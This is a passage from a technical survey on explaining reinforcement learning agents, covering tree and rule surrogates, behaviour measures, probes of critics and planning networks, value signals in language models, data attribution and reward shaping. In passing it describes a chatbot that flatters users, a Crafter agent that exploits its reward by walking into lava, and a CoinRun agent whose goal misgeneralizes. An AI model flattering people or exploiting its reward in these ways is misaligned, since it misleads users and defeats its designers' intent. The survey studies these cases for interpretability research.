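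For agents without action values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities, with the weakness described above. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that although one can always trace the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, nobody could work through a deep tree unaided. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that if a tree can't approximate the original agent well, the tree will perform badly.

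### Trees and rules in 2026

Recent work has extended such copies to harder games and to logical rules, but often with plain imitation. Qian and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes from each agent and fitted three kinds of copy to the agent's actions, giving every state equal weight. The decision tree and the logistic regression choose between separate actions. The linear regression predicts the number of the action and rounds it, so an output of 6.76 means action 7, as if action 7 lay naturally between actions 6 and 8. The table shows how much of the original agent's return each copy kept:

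| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |

For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree matched the agent's action in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%. However, the tree earned less than half the agent's return and the logistic regression almost twice as much. As in the corridor problem, counting matching actions does not show how much each mismatch affected the return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return is the better measure. That is reasonable for someone who wants a readable replacement for the agent, but a copy that earns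 almost twice the agent's return is also a poor explanation of it. Qian and colleagues print readable trees cut to a depth of three, while the scores come from the full trees.

Logical rules are easier to read than learned features. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that fits examples of an agent's decisions. A person first defines the vocabulary, such as "a shelf to be delivered lies to the north at distance 1". In a simulated warehouse where two robots deliver shelves, one learned rule was that a robot carrying nothing should move forward if a shelf to be delivered is at most one cell to the north.

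The rules look sensible but cover only part of the behaviour. Veronese and colleagues measure this with the activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that the rules would also have produced in the same state. For the warehouse robots, it rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Even 30% may overstate how well the rules match the agent, because the measure ignores cases where a rule recommends an action and the agent does something else. A rule to move forward in every state would score 100% for that action.

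The results for individual actions are more informative. The rate for loading a shelf grew substantially during training, while the rates for movement stayed nearly flat. Veronese and colleagues explain that loading has a single, unambiguous effect, whereas a robot can replace one right turn with three left turns. When actions are equally good, it makes little difference which one the agent takes, so the action-value gap is small and rules fail to capture the choice. The loading rules also transferred best to larger warehouses with fewer shelves to deliver at a time.

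Comparing rule sets can also reveal changes that don't show up in the return. In a game where two agents guard a target from a third, Veronese and colleagues measured how often different rule sets led to the same actions in the same states. The rules kept changing after the return had levelled off. The two guards' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the opponent's, probably because each guard covered a different place.

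### Habits that no single decision explains

Some behaviour worth explaining does not show up in any single decision. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. The song may be a good choice each time, but it plays too often. It would be only slightly better than the next-best song, so neither a summary of critical states nor an explanation of a single action would reveal the problem.

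They therefore define a behaviour measure as any function that turns a policy into a number:

m: policy → number

For the recommender, m could be the average probability of playing the song over a fixed set of requests:

m(π) = average of π(*The Final Countdown* | request) over the set

Here m(π) is about 0.1, and we can restate "why does it keep playing that song?" as "why is m(π) so high?". For a car that follows too closely, m(π) could be the probability of not slowing down, averaged over situations where another car is just ahead. For a chatbot that flatters its users, m(π) could be the probability of answering "You're right to push back".

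Because the set of situations is fixed in advance, m can be calculated from the policy's probabilities without running new episodes. One can also work out how each of the policy's parameters affects m, which some explanation methods need. However, m does not measure the consequences of the behaviour, so a measure of dangerous driving counts dangerous choices and not crashes.

The paper defines the problem but does not implement a method for explaining a behaviour. It analyses three existing methods that could target m instead of their usual quantity: data attribution, which traces a policy's choices back to training examples; the Shapley values of SVERL; and a method that finds the smallest change to a policy needed to reach a given return. With m as the target, the last method would look for the smallest change that makes the recommender play the song less often.

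To show how their measure behaves, Rachum and colleagues trained a PPO agent to drive on a simulated highway and picked six situations in which a lane change or acceleration caused a crash two steps later. The measure is the average probability of those actions. Early in training, the agent learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping to the right, and the share of episodes it survived rose from 4% to 85%. It then learned to drive faster, because the extra reward outweighed the extra collisions. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that the reward function explains this behaviour without any special method.

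Choosing which situations to measure is the hard part. If a measure of overtaking is based on a driver who pulls out 20 metres behind the next car, a driver who pulls out at 10 metres would get a low score, although both overtake. A policy's choices may also be arbitrary in situations it never meets, so including those situations could make the agent appear to have a habit it never shows.

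## What value and policy networks represent

A large gap between action values shows that a state matters to an agent, but not what the agent has learned about it. Suppose a critic gives a high value to a screen with a diamond on it. It may have learned only that diamonds often precede rewards, or it may also have learned that mining one requires the right tool. To find out, researchers edit the state and see whether the value changes, or examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers output.

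### Ranking edited states

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited states in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures on a new map in every episode. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health rises or falls. Naderi and colleagues used PPO to train an agent without memory for 10 billion steps. It sees only its surroundings, inventory and levels of health, food, water and energy.

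Their expected-ordering test resembles the counterfactual states used to explain a policy's actions, but it examines the critic:

1. Pick states with some property, such as a diamond in front of the agent.
2. Make copies of each state that differ only in one or two respects.
3. Have someone who knows the game rank the copies by how much reward should follow.
4. Count the states in which the critic's values follow the ranking.

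Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. From 10,000 recorded episodes, Naderi and colleagues took the moments just before the agent first mined a diamond and made four versions of each, with only the diamond, only the pickaxe, both or neither. The version with both should have the highest value.

| Test | Expected ordering | States | Critic agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Diamond with iron pickaxe is the best of four versions | 3,483 | 95.61% |
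| Iron | Iron with stone pickaxe is the best of four versions | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Plant | A ripe plant beats an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Water | Seeing water adds most when health and water are both low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Food | Seeing a cow adds most when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.24% |

A critic that ranked the copies at random would pass the diamond and iron tests a quarter of the time and the plant test half the time, so these results are far above chance. But a critic could also rank the copy with both a diamond and a pickaxe highest by adding a separate bonus for each, without having learned that mining the diamond requires the pickaxe. This is unlikely, because extra items usually lower this critic's values, though the success rate alone does not rule it out. A more direct test would compare how much the pickaxe adds to the value with and without a diamond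 in view. The water and food tests make comparisons of this kind.

The edits are also not quite neutral, because Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds with stone, which the agent can mine. The states come from moments just before a success, so the test covers only diamonds within reach, not whether the critic can evaluate a route to a distant one.

### Inventory, progress and lava

The critic's value starts high in each episode and falls to nearly zero as the agent runs out of achievements to collect. Since the agent has no memory, the critic has to judge progress from the current observation. Naderi and colleagues suspected that it used the inventory, so they swapped the inventories of an early and a late observation from each episode. In 89.06% of episodes, both observations had a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one.

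This is a sensible shortcut, because an agent that holds a stone pickaxe has usually already received the reward for making it. It also makes the expected-ordering test harder to interpret. The critic usually values a view of stone less when the agent has a wood pickaxe, because stone is common and the pickaxe signals progress. An expert might expect the opposite, since mining stone requires a wood pickaxe. A critic can therefore fail the test because the expert's ranking overlooked a relevant factor.

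Another pattern in the recorded episodes was that 69.0% of them ended with the agent walking into lava. The reward function offers an explanation. Lava ends the episode at no cost, while starving from full health costs up to 0.9 before discounting. Losing and regaining health also costs a little, because the loss comes first. With γ = 0.99, losing a unit of health at step 10 and regaining it at step 30 gives

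−0.1 × 0.99⁹ + 0.1 × 0.99²⁹ ≈ −0.017

An agent with few achievements left to earn can therefore do better by ending the episode. In the last state before the agent entered the lava, food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's value was negative in 71.84%. Naderi and colleagues call states with negative values "depressed", but the reward arithmetic explains the behaviour without a comparison to depression.

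They then trained a new agent with an extra penalty of 2 for dying. It stopped ending episodes this way and became better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant. A penalty would also teach an agent to avoid lava it had been entering by accident, so this result does not prove that the first agent sought it out. The low food, water and energy levels are better evidence that it did. The critic's negative values are only indirect evidence, because the policy chooses the actions.

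### Does the critic contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has formed an implicit world model. *General agents contain world models* defines a world model more strictly, as a model that predicts, with limited error, the probability of each next state after an action. The expected-ordering test does not measure whether the critic can predict next states.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ambiguity that belief maps were designed to resolve. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, for example, all states at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so the values do not show which of them an action leads to.

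They prove when the ambiguity disappears. If nothing in the environment is random, then

Q(s,a) = r(s′) + γV(s′)

and if the right-hand side is different for every possible next state s′, the action value reveals which one follows. A single reward function can then be enough. With randomness, Q(s,a) is an average over several next states, and different mixtures can have the same average. A value of 5 could mean a certain 5 or an even chance of 0 and 10. For environments with finitely many states, the guarantee then needs at least as many goals as states, where each goal has its own reward function.

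In practice, fewer goals can be enough. Letcher and colleagues hold an agent's action values fixed and adjust a candidate model of the environment until it is consistent with them. In a four-room grid, this recovered the environment almost perfectly from 1 goal when moves were predictable, from 4 when wind disturbed them and from 20 when the agent sometimes teleported. For a simulated arm trained to reach four positions, the recovered model was good enough to train new policies for reaching particular speeds.

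The Crafter critic is far from meeting these conditions. It learned from one reward function, sees only part of a map that changes every episode, and estimates only V(s), without separate values for actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof for general agents to partial views and randomised policies, but the proof still concerns agents that can pursue many goals. The Crafter results support the narrower claim that the critic's estimates change in the right direction in response to several of the game's rules. They come from a single training run, so other agents may learn different shortcuts.

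### Tracing a value to hidden features

Editing states shows what affects a value but not how the network computes it. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) looked inside a PPO agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted for time.

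Hilton and colleagues assigned credit to the activations of a hidden layer, rather than to pixels as input saliency does. They used integrated gradients, which ESP uses to compare actions, but with activations of zero in place of the foil. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few features and labelled each one from the image patches that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left.

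These features helped explain errors. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the coin-collecting character, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature.

To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a given feature. They tested each version on 10,000 levels:

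| Network | Failed at buzzsaws | Failed at left-moving enemies | Failed at right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The damage was mostly limited to the object named in the label, which is much stronger evidence for the labels than a plausible heat map. The damage also shows that the policy uses these features, even though Hilton and colleagues found them by analysing the value, because the actor and critic share the layer. The labels are incomplete, though. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

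The method worked well only when training was varied. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 fixed levels, and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training forces a network to learn general features that people can also recognise. They regard this explanation as highly unproven, partly because the ratings were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on.

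An actor and critic can also diverge despite sharing layers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a CoinRun agent tested in situations unlike those it trained on. The critic gave the highest value to states where the agent was touching a wall it had not yet passed, but the actor went past the wall and kept moving right. Anyone predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

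### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The clearest evidence that an agent without an explicit world model can learn part of one comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that repeats its computation three times before each move. They suspected that it stored a plan as two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each.

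To look for these facts, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a network's activations. The labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so they were reading information that the network had already computed.

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent used this information. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the required direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they used weights from untrained probes:

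| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success with untrained probes varied widely, but trained probes did better at every layer. The agent's plans also became more accurate when it had to wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it were using the time to search.

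*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found the plan in a similar network without using probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 mark the squares along future paths. Erasing what these channels stored from one step to the next cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

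Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that connect these channels. Some extend a path by one square in the direction of a push, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along the path and erase it so that another route can replace it. These weights encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a transition model in the strict sense. Strengthening them by a factor of 1.4 allowed an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other training runs.

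These networks have activations arranged in the same grid as the puzzle, which makes plans easier to find. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence for another type of network and another game, but leave open whether agents learn to plan in general.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Probes can also show when an agent learns concepts that people use. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed DeepMind's AlphaZero for a broad range of human chess concepts and mapped when in training, and where in the network, each one appeared. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never studied human games, so finding these concepts in its network suggests that some of them are useful for playing chess well in general.

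This approach can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new ones from AlphaZero and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters became better at solving such positions after studying these concepts. This is a demanding test of whether an explanation is useful to people, though a small one, and it does not show how often AlphaZero relies on a given concept when it chooses a move.

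A chess network can contain a strong algorithm that does not always determine its moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that the policy network of the engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead to future moves in some positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned priors, the network's general preferences among moves, can override this look-ahead.

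### Value signals in language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, but they can also learn from rewards described in a prompt. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3 70B played a game in which it chose left or right twice and only the second choice earned a reward. It often found the best choices within 30 episodes, without any change to its weights.

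Demircan and colleagues fitted a Q-learning model to these choices and calculated its temporal-difference error at every step. To find a matching signal in Llama's activations, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a small number of active features. The best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the error. Switching it off made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner, whereas switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make it less like a Q-learner.

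This is good evidence that the feature matters for learning from rewards, but a correlation of 0.58 means it shares only about a third of its variance with the error. A feature that was equally active but unrelated to reward would also have been a stricter control.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for state values, meaning the chance of reaching a correct answer, in models trained to solve maths problems. A probe could predict success from less than 1% of a layer's activations. Setting the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on a maths test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing random activations reduced it to 74.6%. Zeroing the top 1% in an early layer barely affected factual recall.

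Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. The selected activations may simply be unusually large, so removing them could disrupt reasoning even if they do not represent value.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) derived a "value axis" for Qwen3-8B from conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule. The axis is the average change in activations from before to after the point in a paragraph where the model satisfies the rule. Pushing activations up the axis made Qwen more confident in its maths answers and less likely to change its approach, and pushing them down had the opposite effect.

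Jiang and colleagues also trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word. After training, that word had the highest value of the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When the trained models had to use the word in a program, they wrote fewer comments, as they did when pushed up the axis. But raising an option's value in the prompt did not make the model choose it more often. The axis therefore seems to represent confidence in the current course rather than the action values used to rank alternatives.

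### Information the agent does not use

A successful probe shows that a quantity can be predicted from a network's activations, but the network may not use it. The probe may rely on something correlated with the quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that instead detects how common a word is. Even if the network represents the quantity, later layers may not use it.

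*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes three levels of evidence for robot policies. A quantity is weakly decodable if a probe works on data like its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe still works after researchers change the inputs that determine the quantity. It is steerable if changing the signal changes what the robot does. The Sokoban plans are steerable in this sense. In the Crafter study, nobody changed the critic's activations to see how the policy would respond.

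*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) reports that probes could estimate success from the activations of robot policies, even when comparing moments from the same task and time step. But probes did about as well on activations from CLIP and DINOv2, general-purpose vision models that were not trained to control a robot. A value-like signal may therefore come from a good description of the scene and need not be involved in choosing actions.

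Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that represent the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from these activations, but replacing them had no effect on the answer.

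In the most direct comparison between values and choices, *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to rank the actions available to three language models in a grid maze and a simulated online shop. In the maze, the best action was the one that led to the shortest route on the part of the map seen so far. The probe ranked the best action first while the model chose a worse one in 34.2% to 58.3% of maze states, and the reverse happened in at most 1.8%. In the shop, the probe was right and the model wrong in 39.8% to 43.9% of comparisons.

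The probes learned from correct rankings, so they may have combined facts about walls and distances into a ranking that the models never compute. Pushing activations in the direction the probe used for ranking had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues then measured how activations naturally change when the values of actions differ, for example when a cell in the maze is blocked instead of free. Adding these changes influenced choices more reliably, especially in later layers. When the probe decided which action to favour, adding them raised one model's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452. The information the probe read was therefore good enough to improve the model's decisions, though the model had not been making full use of it.

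## Tracing a preference back to training experience

Editing a state or probing a network can show what an agent has learned, but not which experience it learned that from. Data attribution estimates how a model would differ if it had trained without a given example. Retraining without each example in turn usually takes too much computation, so methods made for supervised learning approximate the effect, often from gradients. They assume that removing one example leaves the rest of the data unchanged, as it does for a photo classifier. This assumption does not hold for an agent that gathers its own data, because removing one experience can change how the agent acts and therefore what data it gathers later.

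### One record that changes the choice

Suppose that in the two-action example, with γ = 0.9, the payment at the end of B varies. Action A always pays 1. The agent has tried B four times and received 3, 1, 1 and 1, and it works out its values from the average of its stored records:

Q(A) = 1

Q(B) = 0.9² × (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.215

The agent prefers B. Without the record of the payment of 3, the average falls to 1, Q(B) falls to 0.81, and the agent prefers A. That record comes from two steps after the choice between A and B, and it affects Q(B) only because the agent learns each value from the value of the next step. A search limited to records of the state where the agent makes that choice would miss it.

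This calculation keeps the other three payments, as a supervised method would. But if the payment of 3 had come first and the agent had not learned from it, its estimate for B would have stayed at zero. Without exploration, the agent would have kept choosing A and never received the three payments of 1, so Q(B) would be 0 instead of 0.81. Over a long training run, each such difference changes the data used for the next update.

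### Records in a fixed dataset

The problem is simpler when the data really are fixed. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, studied off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. Hospital records of past treatment, for example, can help to evaluate a proposed treatment rule. They define a record's influence as

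influence(j) = estimate without record j − estimate with all records

In the example above, the payment of 3 has an influence of −0.405 on Q(B), a third of Q(B) in magnitude. Each payment of 1 has an influence of +0.135. Recomputing all the values to find each record's influence would be slow, because a change in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it. Gottesman and colleagues therefore derived exact formulas for several common estimators.

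The researchers applied the method to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, using 6,863 recorded transitions. Six of these transitions each changed the estimate by more than 5%. In one, a patient's blood pressure appeared to drop sharply but nobody treated it. This record had an influence of 29%. An intensive-care doctor saw that the surrounding readings were normal and judged the low one to be a measurement error or a harmless dip. In another, the recorded time of treatment was probably wrong. After they corrected each record, the method no longer flagged it.

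Removing one record at a time can miss influence that several records share, just as hiding one input feature at a time can miss influence that several features share. A record's measured influence also depends on the estimator. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three estimators to the same simulated cancer data, the five most influential trajectories differed for each.

Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, explain an agent's actions by removing whole groups of trajectories. They work with offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from recorded experience without acting in the environment:

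1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups similar trajectories.
2. For each group, a new agent trains on all the data except that group.
3. To explain an action, the method finds the new agents whose actions in that state differ most from the original agent's.
4. Among the groups these agents trained without, it credits the one whose removal changes a numerical summary of the dataset the least.

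In a small grid world with ten groups of trajectories, the new agents chose a different action from the original agent in 2% to 14% of states, and only three groups ever received credit. Some of the credited trajectories were far from the cell where the agent made its decision.

The results for Seaquest are less convincing. Whichever group was missing, the new agents chose a different action from the original in 90% to 94% of states. The game has 18 actions, so an agent acting at random would differ about 94% of the time. Step 3 therefore rules out very few groups, and step 4 largely decides the result. The two groups whose removal changed the dataset summary least received 31% and 26% of the credit, and no other group received more than 11%. These attributions may reflect the summary more than what the agent learned.

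Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people to pick the trajectory that best explained an action, and 70% of the choices matched the method's. They treat the other 30% as cases where participants failed to identify what influenced the agent, which assumes the method was right.

### Explaining an action by a recurring behaviour

A long trajectory may contain several behaviours, so tracing a preference to the whole trajectory can be vague. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide offline data into shorter segments. A network compresses sequences of states and actions into a limited set of codes, and an algorithm groups the codes by how often one follows another and how similar they are. The groups in Seaquest included "filling oxygen" and "moving left", and those in a grid world included "crossing lava".

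For each group, Rishav and colleagues train a model to imitate the actions in its segments. They attribute an action to the group whose imitator comes closest to the policy's output. This shows which group's behaviour the action resembles, but not that the agent learned the action from those segments, because they do not remove the segments and retrain the agent. The paper gives example attributions but does not measure their accuracy.

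Five of the twelve labels in the grid world mention exploration, so learning that an action belongs to one of them explains little. The grouping formula may also contain a misprint. It adds the squared distance between two codes to the strength of their connection, which would link dissimilar codes more strongly, the opposite of the stated aim.

### Credit within one round of training

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, extended data attribution to agents that gather their own data. PPO works in rounds. The agent collects a batch of records with its current policy, updates the policy on them, and then collects a new batch. Within a round the data are fixed, so Hu and colleagues measure influence there:

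influence(z) = Σⱼ ∇f(θⱼ) · ∇L(θⱼ, z)

Here θⱼ denotes the policy's parameters at update step j, and the sum covers the steps in the round that use record z. L is the record's contribution to the objective that training is meant to increase, and f is the quantity to explain. The dot is an inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results.

Training on z moves the parameters in the direction of ∇L, and the influence is positive if this increases f. Suppose ∇f is (1, −2). A record with gradient (3, 1) has an influence of 3 − 2 = 1, so training on it increases f. A record with gradient (1, 2) has an influence of 1 − 4 = −3, so training on it decreases f.

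For explaining an action, f is log π(a|s). For explaining the return, f is the average, over the round's records, of log π(a|s) times the estimated advantage. f could also be a measure of behaviour, as Rachum and colleagues propose.

Hu and colleagues used the formula to follow how a simulated driver learned to slow down when close behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic. Later, they came from similar situations, with a car close ahead. Near the end of training, most influences were close to zero and the pattern was mostly noise.

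The records that hurt the return most tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates. In a grid game where the agent must avoid holes, many of these estimates had the wrong sign compared with the average of simulated episodes, so training encouraged poor actions or discouraged good ones. Errors like these may come from the critic. *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots a critic's error on the final episode's data over a grid of possible weights. *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds snapshots from different points in training, but neither kind of plot traces an error to a particular experience.

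When Hu and colleagues removed harmful records from each batch before updating, agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard PPO. Removing records at random gave worse results than standard training. In a test on making a language model less toxic, filtering cut the total running time to about a quarter. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) also filters training data by influence when tuning language models.

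These gains are good evidence that the scores identify unhelpful records, but they don't show that each score is accurate. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, probably because the records' influences don't simply add up. The scores also measure a record's effect only up to the end of the round. If a record leads an agent to explore a new area, most of its effect comes later, from the data the agent collects there.

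*Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) estimates, without retraining, how an agent that reuses stored experience would perform without a given record. The method switches off part of the network whenever the agent learns from that record, then runs that part alone to make the estimate. The estimate is approximate because the record can still affect that part indirectly, through values learned from other estimates.

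### Replaying the whole log

If an agent stores its values in a table, one can replay every update exactly, with any record left out. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, did this for a car in the driving simulator CARLA. At one junction, the trained agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. They traced this choice to a single record from training episode 435, in which going straight from the same state took the car off the road.

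| Training log | Value of braking left minus value of going straight | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 | Brake left |
| Record kept, but without its penalty | 0.48 | Brake left |
| Record removed | −1.49 | Go straight |

The record lowered the value of going straight from 41.65 to 32.53. It also lowered the value of braking left, from 40.16 to 38.67, presumably because that value depends on the values of later states. Without the penalty, the record still produces a narrow preference for braking, partly because leaving the road ends the episode and any chance of further reward.

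Irfan and colleagues also replayed the log after removing all of a training stage's bad experiences, or only their penalties. They then examined 47 decisions made shortly before the resulting agents crashed or otherwise failed. In 46, changing a small group of these bad experiences made the original agent choose the failing agent's action, and in 25 changing just one was enough. Changing the same number of other, randomly chosen bad experiences never changed the choice. But many of the agent's decisions were nearly tied, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two highest values on the full route, so some may have been easy to reverse. The replay also keeps the rest of the log fixed, although an agent that had not left the road during a removed experience might have driven differently afterwards.

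### Credit across many rounds

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a record's influence across several rounds of PPO. It divides this influence into an optimisation effect, which is how the record changes later updates on the same data, and a sampling effect, which is how it changes the data the agent collects. In Lunar Lander, some records that looked harmful within one round helped in the long run.

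To test the estimates, they removed groups of records, retrained with freshly collected data, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. Hu and colleagues adapted the gradient method TracIn. Ant and HalfCheetah are simulated robots.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 |
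| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to support confident claims about individual records. Including the sampling effect made almost no difference, though the test covered only two rounds, which gives changes in the data little time to build up. Liu and colleagues also used the optimisation effect to filter records over windows of up to five rounds, which reduced the data needed to match standard PPO by an average of 42.8%.

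Rege's *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves that replaying logs cannot, in general, recover a record's full effect, even if one could replay every possible future. Two environments can give identical results under replay and still differ in how their later data respond to a change in the agent. The error shrinks when the learning steps are small enough, which may help explain why the sampling effect mattered so little in Liu and colleagues' work.

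With larger steps, replay can even give the wrong sign. Some learning rules give more weight to a success with an action that the agent rarely takes. Suppose the agent succeeds twice with the better of two actions. The first success makes that action more likely, so the agent learns less from the second. Replay counts this reduction in learning, but not that the first success made the second more likely. Rege gives a different explanation, in which a reward of zero steers the agent towards the better action. This conflicts with the paper's own example of a learning rule, under which a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

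One way around the problem is to reweight each possible future by how much more or less likely the altered agent would be to produce it. This works if the agent affects later data only through its actions, and if its learning rule and action probabilities are known. Many environments meet the first condition, but the calculation averages over many possible futures, and a training run records only one. The weights are also products over many steps, so they can become extreme in long runs.

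A stronger test than Liu and colleagues' two-round comparison would remove records early in training, let the agent collect new data from then on, and compare the final policy with the prediction. It would need many runs, because chance differences in exploration can easily hide the effect of a single record.

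## Explaining the reward function

A training record influences an agent partly through its reward, as the CARLA replay showed. The question "what reward explains this behaviour?" can mean several things. A designer may want to know what behaviour a hand-written reward function encourages. A developer who trains a reward model, a network that predicts rewards from human feedback, may want to know what the network has learned to reward. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour may want to know what reward would account for it.

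The reward designers give an agent can differ from a reward that explains its behaviour. Designers rewarded the CoinRun agent only for reaching the coin, but a reward for moving right would explain its behaviour in unfamiliar levels equally well.

Reading a short reward function and doing some arithmetic may be enough, as with the Crafter agent that walked into lava. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) covers ways to explain rewards that are weighted sums of features, and proposes tests of whether people understand them.

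### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can change a reward function in a particular way without changing the best policy. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with Φ = 0 wherever an episode ends. The shaped reward is

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof takes two lines:

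G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = G − Φ(s₀)

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

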